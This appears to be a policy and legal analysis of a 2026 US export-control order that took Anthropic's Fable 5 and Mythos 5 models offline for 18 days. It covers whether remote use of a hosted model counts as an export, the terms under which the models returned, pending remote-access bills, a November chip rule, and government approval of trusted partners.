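### Eighteen days without the newest models

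All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Opus 4.8, which was already the fallback for requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. For many users, the shutdown meant getting this weaker model for every request instead of only the blocked ones. Anthropic had reported that Fable 5's advantage grew with the length and difficulty of a task, so people with long, complex projects lost the most.

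Cosmic, which sells a content management system with AI agents, automatically switched its customers' agents from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* notes that those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after July 1 unless customers switched them back. A customer who missed the notice could have gone on using the weaker model for months. Greenberg Traurig points out that some integrations adopt the latest model automatically, so a company might have depended on Fable 5 before the shutdown without having chosen it.

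There is little evidence that the order caused serious harm. Nolan reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but Carns was making a broader point about Britain's lost technological leadership. Few hospitals would have made a model essential to their work within three days of its launch. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. If the same order had come a year after launch, far more organizations would have built and tested products around the model.

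The loss was worse for the defenders who used Mythos 5, because no public model offered an equivalent. The approved American institutions waited two weeks for permission to resume, and foreign partners were still waiting at the end of June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Several French politicians concluded that their country should not rely on technology that another government could shut off.

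Individual subscribers lost most of a trial period. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost through June 22, but the shutdown ended the trial after less than four days. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits through July 7. From July 8 they had to pay for each use, according to Android Authority (2026). Anthropic had already announced at launch, before the order, that Fable 5 would move to usage credits after the trial.

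### The terms of return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He said on X that neither model required a license any longer, and that his department had worked with Anthropic over the previous two weeks to analyze and approve Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

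The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, not to other jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

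The new classifier also blocks harmless work more often. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 until it could refine the system, but it published no rate for these false alarms. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders. She was right that it would make the model less useful to them, but the block rate suggests that the fix at least partly worked.

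CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong." If that judgment covers the old safeguards, as the wording suggests, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose failure led the department to act. These positions are compatible, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw. But the account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it favorably.

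Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promises to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promises to have its staff work beside the government's testers, report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence before publishing it, and set aside computing power for joint research.

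Anthropic had already been doing some of this. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch. It is hard to tell from the published terms how much the company conceded to get the controls lifted and how much it was already doing.

The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if the situation changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. A dispute over whether Anthropic had reported a jailbreak quickly enough could therefore lead to another shutdown. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

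The government lifted its control on foreigners in return for closer cooperation with officials and a classifier that applies to Americans and foreigners alike. None of the published terms requires Anthropic to learn its users' nationality. An order requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique by a certain date would have addressed the same flaw without excluding anyone. Export control law gave Lutnick a fast way to stop access, but a license requirement is poorly suited to ordering the repair of a safeguard.

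### What lawyers told customers to change

Most contracts for hosted AI were not written for a legal order that removes a working model. Spencer Fane observes that an 18-day suspension falls between short outages, for which providers usually give service credits, and very long failures, which may let the customer end the contract. The firm recommends separate terms for government-caused shutdowns, with remedies that grow over time, starting with notice and reduced fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract.

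A company that resells AI also has obligations to its own customers. If a software supplier promises a bank that its product will work every day, the supplier may be in breach if it loses access to the underlying model. Force majeure clauses excuse a party from performing when events outside its control prevent it, but they do not always cover government action. Spencer Fane advises companies to name this risk explicitly and say how quickly the provider must offer a substitute.

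Restoring a model can also cause a dispute. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocked ordinary coding more often, so customers who had bought it for that work received a somewhat different service. Spencer Fane suggests that contracts should specify whether a government-required change to safeguards counts as a material change, and who bears its cost.

Greenberg Traurig focuses on customers, advising them to list every tool that can reach a controlled model, directly or through a supplier, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. The firm warns against moving work to another model before checking internal policies, promises to clients and any industry rules. These checks could delay a switch that takes a programmer only minutes.

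Large customers are the most likely to get such terms. A provider with hundreds of millions of users will not negotiate with each of them, and no contract can oblige it to keep a model running against a federal order. Spencer Fane also recommends that providers promise to tell customers promptly about any pending or threatened export control. On June 12, a provider that kept this promise could have given its customers only about four hours' warning of the letter.

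## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

Commerce withdrew its June order after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on its legality. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order expanded laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

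For the order to apply lawfully to ordinary users, three things had to be true:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the EAR.
2. BIS could require a license for everyone the letter named.
3. Letting one of those people use a hosted model amounts to exporting, reexporting or transferring it.

The claim about use is the hardest to defend, but the letter's legal citations also caused trouble for its breadth.

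### What the letter cited

According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied to every foreign person, as defined in the EAR, and Lutnick did not explain in it which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The EAR's definition excludes permanent residents, so Mayer Brown was probably right that a green-card holder could lawfully have kept access.

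Commerce would probably defend the letter's breadth by citing the risk of diversion. Section 744.22 lets BIS require a license by notice when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in a listed country, even through someone else. An officer in Beijing could open an account through a front company in Lyon, and Anthropic might never find out. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any useful product sold online. It also doesn't explain why the letter covered only foreigners, since an American can pass on a model's answers too.

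The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the EAR. This provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A model with Mythos's cyber abilities fits that description fairly well. However, the statute provides for an interagency process with public comment to identify such technologies. Kessler told Congress that the letter needed no interagency review. That may be true of a notice under § 744.22, but it is harder to reconcile with § 4817.

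Even if both citations were sound, they would let Commerce control only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Neither provision makes using a hosted model count as any of the three.

### The exclusion for published software

Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 was not subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 excludes published software, and the Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible because the exclusion covers software that a company has disseminated widely. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public but Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so the argument could have applied only to Fable 5.

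The argument that Anthropic published the model is not strong even for Fable 5, because subscribers received its answers and not the software. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's better defense, that users never receive the model, since Anthropic can hardly have published a model to people who never received it. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defenses in the alternative, but Anthropic would have had to choose which one to emphasize.

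### Weights and answers

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but an order limited to weights would not have affected customers, because a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers. It would have restricted only people with access to the files, such as some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Server location could also matter. If a provider copies a model to a data center in Frankfurt to serve European customers faster, it has exported the weights to Germany, whether or not anyone there sends a prompt.

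A model's answers do reach the user, and Rozenshtein argues that an answer helping someone carry out a cyberattack could count as technology under the EAR, as information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations cover. This theory is compatible with BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud software, which concluded that remote use does not export software but might export technology. The 2013 controls on intrusion software also cover unpublished technology for developing it. An answer that showed a foreign user how to write a new kind of exploit might therefore be an export of controlled technology, unless an exemption applied.

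But most of a model's answers do not contain controlled technology. A summary of a lease does not tell anyone how to build a controlled product, and much technical advice repeats published information, which is outside the EAR. Anthropic described the flaws in Amazon's report as already known. If they were also published, explaining them again would not by itself export anything the EAR control.

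The letter did not rely on this theory either. The Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. The essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so restricting a model because of what it might write looks like a control on potential access to technology. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were too weak.

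An order that restricted the model's answers could have required Anthropic to withhold specified kinds of technical help from foreign users. Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do something similar for all users, so the order could have set a standard for the classifiers without stopping anyone from using the model for other purposes.

### Access to the running model

Suppose an Indian engineer in Texas asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet formula. The model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends back a few lines of text. The engineer does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. This is a deemed export only if Anthropic released technology or source code to her, and under the EAR a release must reveal that technology or code.

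BIS explained this requirement in a 2016 rule, writing that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch."

The exclusion of object code from the deemed-export rule supports this conclusion. A company can give the engineer a compiled copy of a controlled program inside the United States without making a deemed export, even though she could, with enough effort, reconstruct something like its source code. It would be odd if letting her use a program she cannot copy counted as a release. Commerce could reply that model weights are not object code, since BIS classified them as technology in the category it created in 2025 and has now removed. That would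 matter if Anthropic had given her the weights, but she received only an answer.

The object-code exclusion does not help users abroad, because sending a compiled program to another country is an ordinary export. Whether their use counts as an export depends on whether Anthropic sent anything controlled by the letter out of the United States. The letter covered "sending or taking" the models outside the country, and a prompt from Paris does not move the weights or the program. BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 that remote computing and remote use of software were not exports of the underlying system, and companies relied on those opinions when they built their services.

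Rozenshtein also cites a bill on remote access that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. He reasons that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of hosted American software. This is weak evidence on its own, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law, and one chamber cannot decide what an older statute means. But it is consistent with what BIS had been telling companies.

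### The best case for Commerce

Commerce can argue that its older opinions dealt with a different kind of product. A language model's answers can help train another language model, whereas using a spreadsheet program on someone else's server does not help the user build a spreadsheet program. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of extracting its models' abilities by training on their answers. If enough answers can reproduce those abilities, access may be a slow way of transferring the model. The Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will make this argument.

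The essay replies that people can reverse engineer object code too, and BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. A distilled model is also a different model, with its own weights and usually only some of the original's abilities. A developer can imitate how Fable 5 behaves without learning how Anthropic built it.

The argument from distillation also applies to very few users. Suppose a laboratory needs ten million answers to train a useful imitation. A French hospital that sent 200 prompts a day would take about 137 years to collect them. A court could accept that a laboratory's mass querying releases technology and still reject the same claim about the hospital. Commerce would then have a case for controlling accounts that query heavily, but not for excluding every foreign national.

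Commerce has a better argument that it has the power to change the rules. Its definition of "export" already stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since someone can export technology to India without leaving Texas. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress has apparently ratified that definition by acquiescence. BIS could perhaps extend the definition of a release to some uses of hosted models, but it would need to amend its regulations. The June letter applied the existing regulations to a single company.

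Listing the models on the Commerce Control List would not have settled whether remote use is an export either. A classification determines which item needs a license, but BIS would still have to show that somebody was exporting the item.

### Why sanctions powers are an awkward fit

The main sanctions statute covers "transactions," which describes a paid subscription better than "export" does. Commerce might cite OFAC's ban on certain cloud services under its Russia sanctions as evidence that the government can restrict remote use. But OFAC and BIS act under different statutes. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably cannot use OFAC's reading of "transaction" to widen the meaning of "release" in the EAR.

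The president could have relied on the sanctions statute directly. One possible basis is Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. That order was designed to control imports of risky technology, whereas the June letter restricted the use of an American product. Under the order, agencies also determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. An official could make that finding about a Chinese military laboratory, but not plausibly about everyone who lacks American citizenship or residence.

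A sanctions order would also have to overcome the protection Congress gave "informational materials." According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. The Review also describes the protection as covering materials that already exist, and the model writes each answer only after a user asks, so the argument is harder to make for answers. Anthropic could have countered a theory of export based on answers by pointing out that future answers do not exist yet, but that would have weakened its claim to this protection.

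Sanctions law would have worked better against a short list of organizations. OFAC could have blocked a front company for Chinese intelligence by name, and Anthropic could have closed the company's account without cutting off other users.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for litigation, challenged the order on June 23, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform." Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute, and that the protection for informational materials applied.

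Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Legion wanted its own access back while the case proceeded, to keep its business from being destroyed. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Legion had had access to the model for only three days before the shutdown, so the court would have had good reason to ask how the company had become so dependent on it.

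Mealey's calls Legion Canadian, while MLex and The Next Web call it American. The difference could matter, because a company organized under US law is not a foreign person under the EAR. If Legion was American, the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve it as a company, and the government could attribute Legion's loss of access to Anthropic's decision to switch the model off for everybody. Legion's complaint about its staff's access was more direct. According to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the company argued that members of its development team in Canada had lost access.

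Congress exempted most functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly explained. A customer who sues over an export control therefore has fewer arguments than usual, which is probably one reason Legion argued instead that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No ruling or dismissal appears to be public as of early December 2026. The government can argue that the case is moot because Legion has the model back. Legion can answer that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls, and that a court can rarely decide such a case within 18 days. Judges sometimes let a case continue for such reasons. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the next company to receive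 such a letter will have no precedent on whether use is an export.

### Two bills with the same name

Congress could end the dispute by changing the statute. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in April 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes him telling Congress that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud." The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee. It does not appear to have advanced since then, as ABC News still reported only its passage by the House in mid-November.

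The House's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the item's use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed of planned regulations but not get their approval.

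The bill's definition covers foreign persons from every country, although Lawler presented the bill as a response to China. It also covers any item subject to US export jurisdiction, which could include a hosted model as well as a chip. It can cover a foreign person inside the United States if the server is somewhere else. The definition includes negligent access, but the bill would not lower the intent standard for criminal liability. If Congress had enacted the bill before June, Commerce would have had a much stronger basis for restricting foreign users of Fable 5.

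Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a narrower bill in December 2025, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only users who are outside the United States and have ties to certain countries, including China. It applies only when those users reach the item through a "cloud infrastructure service", which provides basic computing resources that customers rent to run their own software. A subscription to a hosted model would not ordinarily qualify, since the provider runs the model for the customer.

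The Senate bill also requires a finding that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, not just that it could pose one. Its examples include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build biological weapons, that finds and exploits software flaws automatically, or that evades human control by deception. The bill excludes vulnerability reporting and network defense from these examples, much as the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure in 2017. The power would expire after ten years. Within a year, Commerce would have to recommend ways to protect privacy, reduce compliance costs and speed up licensing.

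The Senate bill would help the government stop a Chinese laboratory from renting chips abroad to train a dangerous model. It would not have helped in June, because the government wanted to restrict a finished model that was not on the Control List.

### The November rule on chips in data centers

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on rented chips without waiting for either bill. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

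The rule controls the chips according to what a data center will do with them, without redefining remote use as an export. A supplier needs a license if it knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

An operator might also buy the chips for European customers and sign up a Chinese company a year later. The EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. The operator would need a license before providing more than the permitted amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, this license requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. It also applies when a manufacturer has built the chips into a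 foreign-made product, however small their share of its value.

Nvidia's H100, long a standard AI chip, has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the rule's limit of 12 million. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined a controlled model under the AI Diffusion Rule. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model quickly. But 760 H100s have enough memory to hold about 30 copies of a two-terabyte model, so a customer below the limit could still run a powerful open model for many users.

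Companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among linked data centers, because BIS counts them together. It is less clear how operators should add up customers. BIS describes access for "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies." An operator with ten small Chinese customers might therefore be unsure whether to count them separately or together. The firm recommends that companies comment on the threshold and how to add up customers by the January 19, 2027 deadline.

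Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements can be contested. The 2009 opinion gave the data centers' operators reason to think renting out the chips was lawful.

### Exemptions and checks on customers

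The data-center requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users of shops and social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese-owned shopping site could rent many chips abroad to recommend shoes, but the requirement would apply if it used the same chips for a general language model. An operator who cannot see what its customers are running would have difficulty telling these uses apart.

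A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the suppliers file reports, which Stan says are monthly. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to an American data center company in Malaysia that has this exemption.

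Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The EAR define knowledge so broadly that not asking is a poor defense. If a reseller in Bangkok rents 2,000 chips and has no obvious use for them, the operator would be wise to ask who the reseller's customers are.

Under a January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already required license applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including companies whose ultimate parents had headquarters there. Applicants also had to show that the company receiving the chips would screen out prohibited remote users. The November rule extends these checks to operators who already have their chips.

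These duties are demanding, but a data center that leases hundreds of chips can ask each large customer for ownership records before signing a contract. Anthropic could not do the same with hundreds of millions of users in June. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer whom SC Media UK interviewed, also contrasts the June order with chip controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance.

### Whether the November rule covers finished models

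BIS describes the rule as limiting computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so it applies to some uses of finished models. If a Chinese-owned company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run an open model it has downloaded, the operator needs a license even though the customer is not training anything.

A customer who buys answers from a hosted model is in a different position, because the provider decides how the chips are used and thousands of customers may share them. Still, the rule covers indirect access and computing power provided "to or for" a company. If a provider ran its model in Singapore and one Chinese-owned customer used the equivalent of more than 760 H100s, the provider would have reason to ask BIS whether it needed a license, though very few customers would use that much.

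The rule appears to have no effect on users of a model on servers in the United States, because the operator has not exported the chips and an in-country transfer under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. The rule therefore does not settle whether sending a prompt to an American server is an export.

### Four users of the same model

Suppose an American company hosts a closed model like Fable 5 in Virginia. Four users want to send it prompts: a US citizen in Ohio, an Indian engineer in Texas on a temporary visa, a French bank in Paris, and a firm in Singapore whose parent company is headquartered in China. None is under sanctions, and none will receive the weights or controlled technical information. The table assumes that the June letter is valid and that Congress has enacted each bill.

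| User | BIS's position before June | June 12 letter | House bill | Senate bill | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No license | No license | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Indian engineer in Texas | No license | License needed | Commerce could require a license after finding a serious risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| French bank in Paris | No license | License needed | Commerce could require a license after finding a serious risk | Not covered | Not covered |
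| Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | No license | License needed | Commerce could require a license after finding a serious risk | Not covered, because the firm is not renting computing infrastructure | Not covered, because the chips are in the United States |

In June, the citizen in Ohio would have lost access along with the other three, although the letter did not require it.

If the engineer's employer instead gave her a copy of the weights, that would probably be a deemed export to India, although the employer would need a license only if a specific control or a letter applied. Even if she were a Chinese citizen, the Senate bill would not cover her while she was in Texas, because it applies only to access from abroad. The November rule would not cover her either, because it depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered.

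If the bank and the Singapore firm each rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run an open model, the operator would need a license under the November rule to serve the Singapore firm. The Senate bill could also apply to that firm's rental if Commerce found that the use had demonstrated a serious risk. Neither the rule nor the bill would restrict the bank's rental, although whoever shipped new chips to the data center might need a license because Malaysia is one of the five countries with a diversion risk.

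The Singapore firm could avoid the license requirement for rented chips by paying to use the model in Virginia remotely. If the provider were Anthropic and the Chinese parent owned more than half of the firm, Anthropic's ownership policy would still exclude the firm.

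## Government approval of trusted partners

In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided which organizations could use its most capable cyber model. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had its own list. The department never had to prove in court that using a hosted model is an export. Much of the government's influence over partner lists has come from requests that developers chose to follow.

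### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of previously unknown flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

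Eleven organizations joined Anthropic at launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, but Anthropic appears to have picked the companies itself.

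Starting with companies whose software runs on a large share of the world's machines made sense for safety. But three of the launch members, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, had also recently made deals to expand Anthropic's computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. All three would probably have qualified without those deals, but Anthropic published no scoring that an excluded company could check.

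Members were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. They also signed non-disclosure agreements. According to the press release *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), these agreements had kept members from sharing information about critical flaws. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in a letter, and in May Anthropic added exceptions. The original agreements had worked against the program's purpose, because a flaw in shared software also endangers companies outside the program.

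### The White House's objection

By late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security, and David Sacks and others also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Capacity is normally a matter for a supplier and its customers and has little to do with misuse, though agencies that already used the model may have feared slower service.

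Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about new members, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The government had apparently issued no order, so Anthropic could lawfully have added them immediately.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close work with the government and others before the expansion. The new members were in more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic chose them based on whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had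 to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic did not explain how it had overcome the White House's objection. The two sides may have disagreed more about which organizations were on the list than about how many, since officials had objected to a South Korean company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not compare the lists. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had found NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among them.

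### Executive Order 14409

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made this kind of consultation official policy. Anthropic had worked with officials while they developed the approach.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told several agencies, led by the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security, to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning how close it came to the threshold.

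The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releasing these models. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving access to "other trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gives the government a model on September 1, hospitals and banks on the partner list might get it on October 1, and the public in November or later. The order also does not require the developer to wait for approval after the 30 days end.

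BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, longer than the final version does, and that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

The order favors a broader group of defenders than Glasswing's launch members. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, more accessible to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few of these organizations could meet a test based on harm to 100 million people.

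Another clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only what that section authorizes, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement under export law ten days later without contradicting the order, and Anthropic could not have used the clause to challenge that requirement in court.

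### The annex to the June 26 letter

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted by Reddie, lifted the license requirement for the entities listed in its Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the approval covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

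The sentence Reddie quotes mentions only employees. A listed company that relied on foreign contractors, or wanted to share its access with a separately incorporated subsidiary in Dublin, would have had reason to ask Commerce first.

American organizations had little legal need to be on the list. The June 12 letter restricted exports and access by foreign persons, so a Kansas water utility whose security staff were all US citizens could have used Mythos 5 without an exemption. But Anthropic restored the model only to institutions the government had approved, so an exemption designed mainly for foreign employees ended up determining which organizations could use the model at all.

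Foreign members of Glasswing and some American ones were not on the list. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, so as many as 100 may have been waiting for approval. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which the June order did not name, but they did not have the stronger model.

The delay mattered because members were finding flaws quickly. They reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. That is about 1,100 a day. Anthropic got the total by surveying some of its partners and considers it an undercount.

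Commerce withdrew the license requirement for everyone on June 30. Export law no longer prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to a hospital network in Canada, but Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, domestic and international. The annex had legal force for only four days, but the government still had a say in which other partners got access. Anthropic had just promised officials closer cooperation, and Commerce had reserved the right to restore the controls.

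### GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. OpenAI had planned to offer the model to everyone, but it limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step," according to Mayer Brown. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introducing the change on social media with the words "Bad news."

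By the end of the day, both companies had a restricted model and a list of partners known to the government. Anthropic restricted its model after a legal order, and a cabinet secretary's letter listed its partners in an annex. OpenAI received a request, and its announcement suggests that it chose its partners before telling officials who they were. The announcement does not show whether officials could remove a partner from the list.

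Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The restriction had lasted 12 days. OpenAI's customers didn't lose anything they already used, but some of Anthropic's customers had to move work to an older model. A government that wants more time to examine a model does far less damage by requesting it before launch than by issuing an order afterwards.

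A short preview for selected users is also a familiar safety measure, similar to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The company had already limited its most cyber-capable models to vetted researchers and government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 ready for the public, and neither OpenAI nor the government explained what changed in the 12 days to make officials agree.

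A company can in theory refuse a government request, but a request also leaves dissatisfied customers with nothing to challenge. Legion LegalTech could sue over the letter to Anthropic, but a start-up that wanted GPT-5.6 on June 27 had no government order to take to court, because its supplier had decided to wait in response to a request.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to selected companies at the White House. It decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the presentation or were briefed. The executive order required a classified benchmark but did not require the framework to be secret.

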